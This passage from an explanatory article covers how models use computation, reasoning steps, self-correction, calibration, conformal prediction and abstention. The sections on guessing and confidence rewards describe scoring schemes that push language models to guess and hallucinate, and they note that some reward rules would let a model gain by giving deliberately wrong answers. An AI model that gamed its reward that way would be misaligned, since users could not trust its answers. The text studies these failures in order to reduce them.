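Rule 30 was unpredictable only for networks like these. An ordinary program can apply the rule 64 × 48 = 3,072 times in a fraction of a second and get every cell right. The largest networks had nine layers and had to produce the final row directly, so the result shows what such networks fail to learn and doesn't measure the task's difficulty. Estimates of epiplexity also depend on the method. The simpler of two methods, which takes the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss, typically gives figures several times larger than the more rigorous method, though the two usually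 rank data sets similarly.

Another experiment combined both causes of error. The networks had to predict a row of 32 cells after four steps of rule 30, but up to five of the starting cells were hidden. With five hidden cells, 32 starting rows are possible, and the loss settled at 5 bits, which no computation could remove because the information was missing. But the computation needed to reach this minimum grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the network had to try every possible starting row.

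A third experiment shows that more computation can replace a larger model. The task was to predict 64 steps of rule 54. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out intermediate rows first. With a small computing budget, the direct networks did better by learning more and more about the travelling patterns and their collisions, which takes a long program. Above a certain budget, the networks that wrote out every fourth row suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly. Writing out only two, four or eight rows gave no advantage, probably because each jump was still too long.

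They don't expect this drop to be common. For text and images, a much shorter program may exist in principle, such as a simulation of the underlying physics, but running it would take far more computation than anyone has. With realistic amounts of computation, adding more usually reveals more structure.

In chaotic systems, the precision of the starting state also limits prediction. In the Lorenz system, a set of three equations from the study of convection, the gap between two nearly identical starting states grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) in each interval called a Lyapunov time. Over 30 Lyapunov times, it grows by a factor of about ten trillion, which uses up about 43 bits of precision. Finzi and colleagues gave a network the starting state with 10 bits of precision and trained it to predict the state 30 Lyapunov times later. Its loss was nearly the same as that of a network that received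 no starting state. The first network still learned roughly which states the system visits and how often. If the 10 bits are a rounded measurement, computing for longer could not improve the prediction, because it could not recover the digits lost in rounding.

### Whether computation can create information

Finzi and colleagues say that computation can create information, which seems to contradict a basic theorem. Let W be something one wants to know, X some data about it, and Y anything computed from X without further access to W. The data processing inequality says that Y contains no more information about W than X does:

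I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

The two statements use "information" differently. The number 8,633 is the product of two primes, and in Shannon's sense it already contains full information about them, because only 89 × 97 gives 8,633. But someone who has to find the factors by trying primes in order needs 24 divisions. Writing the factors next to the number adds no Shannon information, but it saves the next reader that work. With a number hundreds of digits long, the reader might never find the factors alone. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes the same distinction: a deterministic transformation can't increase Shannon entropy, but it can make structure accessible to an observer with limited resources.

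The game-playing program AlphaZero is a larger example. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program with unlimited time could find the best move by examining every possible continuation. AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of parameters, learned by playing against itself. In Shannon's sense, the rules and the training program already implied nearly all the information in those parameters, but a player with a minute per move could not derive a great deal of it from the rules in that time.

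The inequality still applies in full to missing information. If W is a coin toss that nobody recorded, no processing of other records will reveal it. According to Finzi and colleagues, if a short, fast program can undo a transformation, the total time-bounded information can increase only by a limited amount. Reversing every sentence in a collection of text would therefore add little, but solving hard problems could add a lot.

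### What reasoning steps add to fixed parameters

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many operations in parallel, but an operation that needs another's result has to wait for the next layer. A model that answers immediately can therefore do only a limited number of operations in sequence. If it writes an intermediate result as a token, it can use that token as input and continue the computation from the first layer.

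Reasoning steps can add a lot of computation. A transformer performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 7 billion parameters performs about 14 billion operations for one token and 14 trillion for a thousand. Reasoning steps therefore raise the limit on how much a bounded model can compute, but not on how much it can store.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. In the table, n is the input length.

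| Steps before the answer | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that shallow parallel circuits can solve (the class TC⁰) |
| About log n | At most those solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Everything that a machine with finite memory can solve, and perhaps more |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly those solvable in polynomial time (the class P) |

A few intermediate steps add little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which log n steps would help, where n is the length of the input. If standard conjectures hold, a transformer that answers immediately cannot determine whether one point can be reached from another in a network of one-way streets, but about n² steps are enough.

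The one-bit parity machine from the second section helps show what the steps do. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision cannot compute parity for arbitrarily long strings if it answers immediately. With one step per digit, it can write down the parity so far, and each step only has to combine the last result with the next digit. The tokens have to contain these results, which Li and colleagues say explains why, in an earlier experiment, a model that wrote a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly.

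They also prove, more generally, that a transformer with T steps can reproduce any circuit of T logic gates by computing one gate per step and writing down its output. But their construction stores the circuit's wiring in the numbers that mark each position in the text, and it allows a different network for each input length, so the parameters may grow with the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal's result is a better guide to a model of fixed size because one network handles inputs of every length, although the precision of its numbers has to grow slowly with the length. Their proof of what the steps make possible also assumes an idealised form of attention and slightly modified layers.

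Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers on tasks such as tracking the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements. Networks that answered directly were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five options. Networks that wrote down the order after every rearrangement solved the task even with few layers. A third group received the intermediate orders as extra training labels but couldn't write them down and read them back. It also failed, so the extra labels alone don't explain the benefit.

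These results concern what a model can do with some setting of its parameters. In the experiments, the researchers wrote the correct steps for the networks to learn from. A model that has to find useful steps by itself may fail, even when some setting of its parameters would solve the problem.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) added prompts such as "Wait" to make reasoning models continue, and found that accuracy did not rise steadily as they reasoned for longer. The paper attributes this to answers becoming more variable, which at first looks like an improvement but later lowers accuracy. Using the same number of tokens for several separate attempts and choosing the most common answer gave up to 20% higher accuracy than extending a single attempt.

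Taking a majority vote among a model's attempts reduces errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and its attempts are independent. The majority of five attempts is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right 85% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 25 is right just 15% of the time. Voting makes the model's answers more consistent in both cases, but it doesn't correct systematic errors.

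### Correcting an answer without outside feedback

A model can also use more computation to review its answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that language models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that reviewing sometimes made their results worse.

Reviewing its answers can make a model less accurate. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and the review corrects 20% of the wrong answers but spoils 10% of the right ones. The corrections add 6 percentage points to its accuracy and the spoiled answers subtract 7, so accuracy falls by 1 point. For this model, a review helps only if it corrects wrong answers at more than 7/3 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. External feedback, such as an error message from running a program, can reduce the number of right answers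 that the model changes.

Later studies are more favourable, though they measure something different. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted errors into models' mathematical reasoning and let them continue. A range of open-weight models (models whose parameters are public), including some without special training for long reasoning, often recovered, either by pointing out the mistake or by returning to the right values without mentioning it. Silver and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning strengthens an ability the models already have.

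However, an inserted error may be easier for a model to detect than its own, because it may look improbable in context, whereas the model assigned its own errors enough probability to write them. *Computational Thinking Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) is more pessimistic, describing successful self-correction as rare and saying that early mistakes usually carry through to the end, but it argues from an example. The studies are compatible if models recover from many slips but have trouble with errors that follow from what they have learned. Huang and colleagues tested models from 2023, so their title may not describe current ones.

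### Checking answers and sharpening

Self-correction is most likely to work when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Finding the factors of 8,633 can take 24 divisions, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Checking is no easier for an isolated random fact such as a person's birthday, because a model that has not stored the date can't tell whether a proposed one is right.

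*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this difference the generation-verification gap. In its framework, a model produces answers, checks them itself, discards or down-weights those that fail, and trains on what remains. The size of the gap largely determines how much the model can improve. Across several model families, a version of the gap grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining.

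*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) measures the gap by having a model produce several answers to each question and using some procedure to select one. The gap is positive if the selected answers are right more often than single answers are on average. Selecting the majority answer produced a positive gap on three sets of test questions. But majority voting is a weak check, because a model that learns to agree with its own majority could also succeed by giving the same wrong answer every time.

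*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes this kind of improvement as sharpening. A model scores its own answers, for example by their total probability, and sharpening shifts it towards high-scoring answers. This can improve results because a model's most probable answers may be hard to find. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. A has ten equally likely continuations, while B has one with a probability of 90%. The complete answer with that continuation has a probability of 36%, compared with 6% for each answer starting with A. A program that always picks the most probable next word starts with A and misses the most probable answer.

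Searching through complete answers would find answers that the model can't yet produce directly, but it takes more computation for every question. If the model is trained on the answers the search finds, the searching is done in advance, and the model can later produce those answers directly.

Sharpening adds no outside information, and it works only if better answers get higher scores. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60%, complete sharpening reduces its accuracy to zero. Sharpening can also damage calibration. A model that gives an answer a probability of 0.6, and is right in 60% of such cases, would become certain of that answer and still be right only 60% of the time.

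### Training a model on its own outputs

Training on its own outputs helps a model if something selects the better ones. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions are right, and a check accepts every right solution and 5% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 solutions, it accepts 300 right ones and 35 wrong ones, so the selected set is about 90% right. If the check accepted right and wrong solutions equally often, the selected set would still be 30% right. AlphaZero has an almost perfect check for complete games, because the rules of chess determine who won.

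Without selection, errors can accumulate. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of models on outputs of the one before. Rare cases disappeared first, and later generations had less and less in common with the original data. Chance alone can cause this. If 1% of sentences mention a certain fact, a random sample of 100 sentences has a 37% chance of omitting it. A model trained only on a sample without the fact never outputs it, so the fact can't come back in later generations.

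When models are trained on the outputs of earlier models, whether the error keeps growing depends on whether the original data stays in the training set. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) proves that, for linear regression, the error keeps growing if each generation's outputs replace the earlier data, but stays below a fixed limit if they are added to it. Experiments with language models and other generative models showed the same contrast.

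The straight-line example shows why. We fit a line to 100 points from the noisy parabola, use it to generate 100 new points with the same noise of 0.1, fit a new line to those, and repeat. The first line has an estimation error of about 0.0003, and every later generation adds about 0.0002. After 50 generations, the total estimation error is about 0.010, nearly twice the approximation error of 0.0056.

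If each line is fitted to all the points so far, generation i makes up 1/i of the data, so it moves the line 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The additions after the first generation add up to 0.0002 × (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...), which is less than 0.00013, so the total stays below 0.0005 however many generations follow.

Keeping the old data limits the additional error, but it doesn't remove the approximation error. Points generated by a straight line contain no information about the parabola's curvature. A larger model with a coefficient for x², trained only on those points, would learn a coefficient near zero, and more generated points would bring it even closer to zero. The larger model would need outcomes from the original process to recover the curve.

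## Stating the uncertainty that remains

Most models still have some error after corrections and extra computation. A model can make that error less harmful by attaching a probability to its answer, giving a range instead of a single number, or declining to answer. The methods for doing this come with guarantees, but these hold on average over many cases, and users can easily overestimate what they imply about a single case.

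### Measuring and restoring calibration

A model's calibration error is the average gap between the probability it gave and the event rate, taken over groups of predictions with the same probability and weighted by group size. For example, suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.9 on 60 days and 0.3 on another 40. If it rains on 48 of the 60 days and 12 of the 40, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

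Small samples make calibration error look larger than it is. With 1,000 predictions spread evenly over ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured error of about 0.03, because the observed rate in each group varies by chance by a few percentage points.

The usual way to correct a model's probabilities is to fit a rule that rescales them, using outcomes the model did not see in training. A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and then converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a single number before this conversion, using the number that best fits those outcomes. For yes-or-no questions, dividing by 2 turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.75 and one of 0.99 into 0.91. A single number takes little data to estimate, but it can correct only a general tendency to be too confident or too cautious. Isotonic regression is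 more flexible and can fit any rule that never reverses the order of two probabilities. Neither method can separate cases that receive the same probability.

A fixed rule also becomes outdated when conditions change. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, study a program that keeps adjusting as outcomes arrive. In each round, an existing model supplies a probability, and the program announces its own and then learns the outcome. After roughly 1/ε³ rounds, the program can have an expected calibration error of at most ε and an expected squared loss at most ε² above the existing model's. Halving ε takes eight times as many rounds, compared with 16 times under the best earlier guarantee.

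Hu and colleagues also prove that no program can do better, apart from a constant factor. Their hard case is a model that already predicts the true probabilities, which cycle through about 1/ε evenly spaced values. By chance, the observed rate at each value stays about ε away from the true probability until that value has come up about 1/ε² times, which takes about 1/ε³ rounds for all the values. Merging neighbouring values would average out more of the chance variation but raise the squared loss.

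Hu and colleagues' program chooses its forecasts partly at random, and their guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, assuming each outcome can depend on anything except the current random choice. The earlier proof that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on some records doesn't apply here, because it builds a record in which each outcome goes against the current forecast. The guarantee therefore describes what will happen on average whatever the forecaster believes, while Dawid's theorem describes what a coherent forecaster expects.

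They tested the method on a network that distinguishes photographs of cats and dogs with 89.6% accuracy. They showed it 2,000 test images 100 times over, and in the second half of the test they reversed each label with 20% probability. Recalibration reduced the network's calibration error from 0.154 to 0.012. But the recalibrated predictions were right only 78.6% of the time, while the network alone would be right about 82% of the time with that many reversed labels. When they applied another method before recalibration, moving each prediction towards the outcome rate for similar predictions, accuracy was 82.4% and calibration error was 0.013. These calibration errors are for the whole test, so opposite errors in the two halves could cancel out, just as errors in different groups can.

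### Ranges from past residuals

When the outcome is a number, split conformal prediction can turn any model's predictions into ranges. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the steps:

1. Divide the data into two parts and fit the model to one of them.
2. Calculate the model's residuals on the other part, and ignore their signs.
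3. Decide how often the ranges should contain the outcome, for example 90% of the time. With n held-out cases, multiply n + 1 by 0.9, round up, and find the residual with that rank, counting from the smallest.
4. For each new input, report the model's prediction plus or minus that residual.

With 99 held-out cases, step 3 selects the 90th smallest residual. If the new case comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its residual is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It is therefore no larger than the selected residual with a probability of 90%. (With fewer than nine held-out cases, the required rank doesn't exist and the range is infinite.)

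The guarantee doesn't require the model class to contain the target or the noise to have a particular distribution, but it holds only on average over all inputs. In the straight-line example with plenty of data, the method gives a range of ±0.205 around the line. The table compares this range with a wider one and with the range for a model that includes x².

| Input x | Line ± 0.205 | Line ± 0.295 | Model with x² ± 0.164 |
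|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.21 | 96% | 99.7% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 98% | 90% |
| 1 | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| Average over all inputs | 90% | 98% | 90% |

The range of ±0.205 misses outcomes most often at the ends, as the line's 95% intervals did earlier, and contains only about two thirds of the outcomes there. Removing the approximation error makes the ranges narrower and equally reliable everywhere.

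A change in the inputs can also break the guarantee. If all new inputs were below 0.1, a range of ±0.205 would contain 79% of the outcomes.

### Why no method can promise 90% at every input

Barber and colleagues illustrate the problem with a doctor who gives each patient a range for a drug's effect. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients and still wrong for everyone under 25. Each patient would prefer a range with a 95% chance of being right for someone with exactly their characteristics.

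No useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Suppose we have 10,000 points from the straight-line example and want a range at x = 0.3 that will contain the outcome 90% of the time. Outcomes might jump to around a million in a strip of inputs a billionth wide around 0.3. The chance that any of our points fell in that strip is 1 in 100,000, so the data would almost certainly look the same with or without the jump. A method that guarantees 90% coverage at x = 0.3 for every possible distribution must therefore include values near a million in its range about 90% of the time, even when there is no jump. The same argument applies to every other value, so the expected length of the range is infinite.

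The argument doesn't apply to inputs that recur, because one can collect several outcomes for each. It also fails if one can assume that outcomes change smoothly with the input. As the data grows, ranges can then contain the outcome at close to the intended rate for every input, but their reliability depends on that assumption. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for ranges meant to contain the average outcome at an input, which is the target under squared error.

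Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker guarantee, that the ranges will be right 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Ranges that are right 99.5% of the time overall automatically meet it, because even if all the misses fell in one group of that size, they would affect only 5% of it. With normally distributed noise, these ranges are 43% wider than ordinary 95% ranges. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better.

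The weaker guarantee requires wider ranges because it covers every possible group, including groups of patients who have little in common. A shorter list of groups allows narrower ones. In the straight-line example, using only held-out cases below x = 0.1 gives a range of about ±0.25 for new inputs there, which contains 90% of the outcomes in that region. It still contains only 80% of the outcomes at x = 0, compared with 96% at x = 0.1. Dividing the inputs more finely would reduce the difference, but each region needs its own held-out cases.

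### Declining to answer

A model can decline to answer whenever its confidence is below some threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and should raise accuracy on the questions it still answers. A developer can estimate that accuracy from held-out questions. For example, if 50 of 1,000 answers above a threshold fixed in advance are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points.

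In the million-facts example, a model that stores the first half of the facts can answer 50% of the questions without error. Its accuracy falls if it also guesses at some of the others. If it instead uses the earlier method of groups of seven and groups of three, the most it can do is favor the groups of seven, where 87.5% of its answers are right.

| Share of questions answered | Accuracy, storing half the facts | Accuracy, storing facts in groups |
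|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 87.5% |
| 67% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 100% | 75% | 83.75% |

The best use of a limited memory therefore depends on whether the model may decline.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how well a model chooses which questions to answer. Suppose a model would get 800 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all. Ideally, it would answer only those 800, for 100% accuracy at 80% coverage (the share of questions answered). At 90% coverage, at least 100 of its 900 answers are wrong, so its accuracy is at most 800/900, or 88.9%. In general, a model with accuracy a on all the questions can reach at most a/c at coverage c, or 100% if c is no larger than a. They call the difference between this limit and the model's actual accuracy at that coverage the selective-classification gap.

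The limit may be unreachable. The model that stores half the facts has 75% accuracy at full coverage, so its limit at 75% coverage is 100%, but its actual accuracy there is 83.3%. To do better, it would have to separate its right guesses from its wrong ones, and for yes-or-no questions that would require already having the answers.

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five sources:

- **Noise:** even the best possible classifier would get some of the answered questions wrong.
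- **Approximation error:** the model gives worse answers than the best possible classifier.
- **Ranking error:** the model answers some questions on which it is less likely to be right than on others it declines.
- **Sampling error:** a finite test set gives only an estimate of the accuracy and the threshold.
- **Remaining causes:** these are mainly optimisation error and differences between the training data and the cases the model meets in use.

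The theorem bounds the gap by the sum of these parts, but its formula for approximation error needs correcting. The formula compares the probability that the model's answer is right with the probability that the right answer is yes. Suppose a model always answers yes, and yes is right 10% of the time for every input. Both probabilities are 10%, so the formula gives an approximation error of zero. But at 10% coverage, the gap is 90 percentage points, while the noise is 10 points and the ranking error is zero. The bound holds if approximation error is instead defined as the accuracy lost compared with the best possible classifier, which is 80 points here.

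### Why rescaling confidence barely changes what a model declines

Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones right, and a test contains equal numbers of each. Its confidence is 99% on the easy questions and 97% on the hard ones. If it answers only the half of the questions on which it is most confident (50% coverage), it answers the easy ones and gets 95% right. Rescaling its confidence to 95% and 65% would make it calibrated, but it would still answer the same questions. If it were more confident on the hard questions, it would answer those instead and get 65% right, and no rescaling that kept the order of its confidence levels could change that.

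Temperature scaling never changes how a model's answers to yes-or-no questions rank by confidence, but it occasionally does when questions have three or more possible answers. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, a model has 57.6% confidence in its answer to one question and 51.2% in its answer to another, and dividing the scores by 3 changes these figures to 41.1% and 42.8%. Such reversals require an unusual combination of scores. Rescaling matters more to a user with a fixed threshold, such as 90% confidence, because it changes how many answers pass.

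Changing how a model ranks its predictions by confidence usually takes information that the original confidence scores leave out. An ensemble can supply some through disagreement among its members, and a loss predictor can get some from the input. Rabanser and Papernot compared several methods on networks that sort photographs into 100 categories. Temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed the gap between the networks' performance and that of a perfect ranking, while averaging five networks reduced the gap the most.

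They also tested two sizes of the language model Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science. The table shows the gap averaged over all levels of coverage.

| Model and questions | Accuracy at full coverage | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 |
| 12 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 |
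| 4 billion parameters, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 |
| 12 billion parameters, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 |

For the smaller model, the gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the MMLU questions and 0.316 on the "noisiest" quarter. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this difference to noise, but they sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on the answers. Exam questions normally have a definite right answer, so some of the disagreement probably reflects difficulty that a better model could overcome. The gap is also bound to be small on easy questions, because a model that is nearly always right has few errors to avoid by declining to answer.

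A model can become unreliable at choosing what to decline when conditions change. The gap grew in tests on corrupted photographs and on cancer images from a hospital not represented in the training data. Rabanser and Papernot also warn that a model may decline more often for some groups of people than for others, and that institutions could use its uncertainty as an excuse to turn people away.

### Tests that reward guessing

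A language model can say "I don't know", but developers have little reason to train it to do so if their tests give no credit for it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that when a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing never scores lower than declining. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and would guess right on a quarter of the rest. It scores 700 if it guesses and 600 if it declines, but guessing also adds 300 false answers.

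"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that nine of the ten widely used tests it examined score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but declining to answer may still score lower than an answer rated fair that contains false statements.

Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, give zero for "I don't know", and state the rule in the question. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

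p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1, the guessing model in the example scores 400, and it would do better to decline.

Stating the threshold allows one model to do well under every penalty, because it can decline more often when the penalty for errors is higher. If a test doesn't state the penalty, a model that often declines does better under some penalties and a model that often guesses does better under others. Testers can also vary the threshold and check whether the model's behaviour follows it, a property Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration. They want existing tests to adopt the rule, since a few separate tests for false answers would not outweigh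 the many that reward guessing.

The argument shows what the scores reward, but not how many false answers would disappear if the scoring changed. Some false answers originate earlier, in the initial training on text. Kalai and colleagues also argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model with only this initial training should give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays. The bound applies to models that reproduce the statistics of their training text. It doesn't apply to a model that always answers "I don't know", but such a model would be useless for most purposes.

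### How often language models decline

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on 20 collections of questions that included false premises, missing details and unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and training for reasoning made models worse at it by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. But in the SimpleQA results in the previous section, reasoning made GPT-5 hallucinate less often. SimpleQA questions have known answers, so reasoning could help by finding them, which it can't do when a question has no answer.

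A model that fails to decline an unsolvable problem may sometimes have the information it needs to do so. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones. Better training might therefore reduce these errors without making the model larger.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) reports how often a model answers accurately separately from how often it declines to answer. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave accurate descriptions for 38.8% of the benchmark's questions. Llama declined about 31% of the questions and gave false descriptions for 30%, while Gemma declined under 3% and gave false descriptions for 58.67%. Llama was right on 56% of the questions it answered, and Gemma on 40%.

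Three other models declined about half the questions: GPT-oss-20B (55.93%), GPT-5-Mini (49.67%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (49.40%). *KGHaluBench* calls this excessive, but the refusal rate alone can't show that. The model that stores half of the million facts also declines half its questions, and for a user who wants no errors this is the best it can do. To judge whether a model declines too often, one would have to make it answer the questions it declined and count how many it got right.

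Models that often decline to answer in one test may rarely do so in another. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice medical questions and offered "insufficient information" as an option. GPT-4o chose this option most often, but only 38.2% of the time. GPT-5 had the highest rate of hallucinated answers, at 80.8%. A list of plausible options may encourage a model to pick one, so these rates may not apply to open questions.

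The models named in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Automatic grading also adds uncertainty, because a mismatch with the accepted answers doesn't prove that the model hallucinated. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a mismatch can occur because the list of accepted answers omits a valid name.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

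Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) observes that this encourages guessing, just as ordinary tests do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train a model to state a confidence q with each answer and include the accuracy of q in the reward. With a squared penalty, the reward is

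c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared penalty is a proper loss in the sense used earlier.

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals p. A model that is right 60% of the time therefore gets an average reward of 0.36 by stating 60%, but only 0.20 by stating 100%. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

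Some proper scoring rules can encourage deliberate errors. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that gives its best answer and correctly states 30% confidence has an expected reward of about −0.31. It could get zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues' proof that the reward favours both accuracy and calibration therefore covers only certain scoring rules.

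*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the squared penalty from the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues by averaging over all thresholds. If the rule's scores are multiplied by 1 − t, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. If the model answers whenever its stated confidence q is above t, averaging over thresholds from 0 to 1 gives q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. These are half the rewards from the formula above. A model trained with that reward should therefore state a confidence that users with different tolerances for error can compare with their own thresholds.

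Other methods apply the squared penalty differently. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains a model on the probability it assigns to each confidence level it could state. It proves that the expected penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the level closest to its true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as the confidence it attaches to the final answer.

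All these rewards depend on someone being able to check the answers. If the grader marks 5% of right answers wrong because they use a name that isn't on its list of accepted answers, a model that is always right will learn to state 95% confidence. Limited capacity also leaves uncertainty that the reward doesn't remove. If a model lacks the capacity to distinguish questions it gets right 90% of the time from an equal number it gets right 50% of the time, it earns the highest reward available to it by stating 70% for all of them.

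## How to judge a claim that a model makes no errors

A model that made no errors would have no uncertainty. Whether anyone can show that a model makes no errors depends mainly on which questions the claim covers.

If there are finitely many questions, one can check every answer. For example, a computer can quickly check a program's products against an independent table for all million pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. Infinitely many questions require a proof. The proof for the one-bit parity machine from the second section is short. Its bit is right before it reads anything, and if the bit is right before a digit, it is still right after that digit. The machine is therefore right for strings of every length.

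Some richer domains are decidable, meaning that a program exists that always finishes and answers every question in them correctly. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) gives the example of Presburger arithmetic, which covers statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication. Imamura notes that the existence of such a program doesn't tell us whether a particular language model will answer correctly. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that the time needed to decide a Presburger statement grows at least doubly exponentially with its length in the worst case, so a model with a fixed limit on computation must decline some long statements or risk getting them wrong.

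### What 3,000 tests without an error show

Most questions that people ask a language model do not come from a finite or decidable domain, so developers have to rely on tests. Suppose a model correctly answers 3,000 test questions, all drawn at random from the kind of questions it will receive in use. If its error rate were 0.1%, the chance of getting them all right would be 0.999^3000, or just under 5%, and a higher error rate would make that chance smaller. A tester can say with 95% confidence, then, that the error rate is below 0.1%. In general, n tests without an error put an upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate at that confidence level, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million error-free tests.

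Passing 3,000 tests hardly distinguishes an error rate of zero from a very small one. A model that is wrong once in 100,000 answers would pass all 3,000 tests 97% of the time. If it answered ten million questions a day, about 100 of those answers would be false.

The calculation also assumes independent tests. If the questions consist of 30 groups of 100 near-copies, and the model gets each group either entirely right or entirely wrong, there are only 30 independent tests and the limit is about 10%. Choosing a model because it passed also weakens the evidence. If a developer tests 20 models separately and all of them have an error rate of 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

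The limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. In the straight-line example, using the line to check whether the parabola is above 1/4 gave the wrong answer for x between 5/12 and 1/2. If all 3,000 test inputs were above 1/2, the line would pass every test, although it is wrong for a twelfth of the range. Testing 3,000 inputs drawn from the whole range would reveal about 250 errors.

### An outcome that contradicts every forecast

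No amount of testing or training can make a forecaster right in every possible world, because one can build a world out of the forecaster's own forecasts. This is called a diagonal argument, and it takes four steps:

1. Take any fixed rule that turns the record so far into a probability for the next event.
2. Apply the rule to the record, which is empty at first.
3. If the forecast is at least 0.5, the event fails to happen. Otherwise, it happens.
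4. Add the outcome to the record and return to step 2.

Every forecast is then off by at least 0.5, as in Belot's game between two players. For example, one program assumes independent coin tosses and starts with every probability of heads equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). Its first forecast is 1/2, so the first toss is tails. Its next forecast is 1/3, so the second toss is heads. The next two forecasts are 1/2 and 2/5, so the tosses are tails and heads again. The result is the strictly alternating record that this program failed to predict earlier.

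Another program could predict that record perfectly by always forecasting the opposite of the last outcome. This second program fails on an even simpler record, in which every outcome is the same. A diagonal argument thus shows that each forecaster fails on some record, but it doesn't show that any single record makes all forecasters fail.

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, used a random version of step 3. If the forecast is x, the event's actual chance is x + 1/2 when x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x when x is larger. A forecast of 30% produces a chance of 80%, and a forecast of 70% produces a chance of 30%. No forecast equals the chance it produces, so the forecaster can't be calibrated. Dawid had already proved that a coherent Bayesian is certain of being calibrated. Oakes's proof ruled out a coherent Bayesian who is calibrated whatever happens, which Dawid had thought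 doubtful but not impossible.

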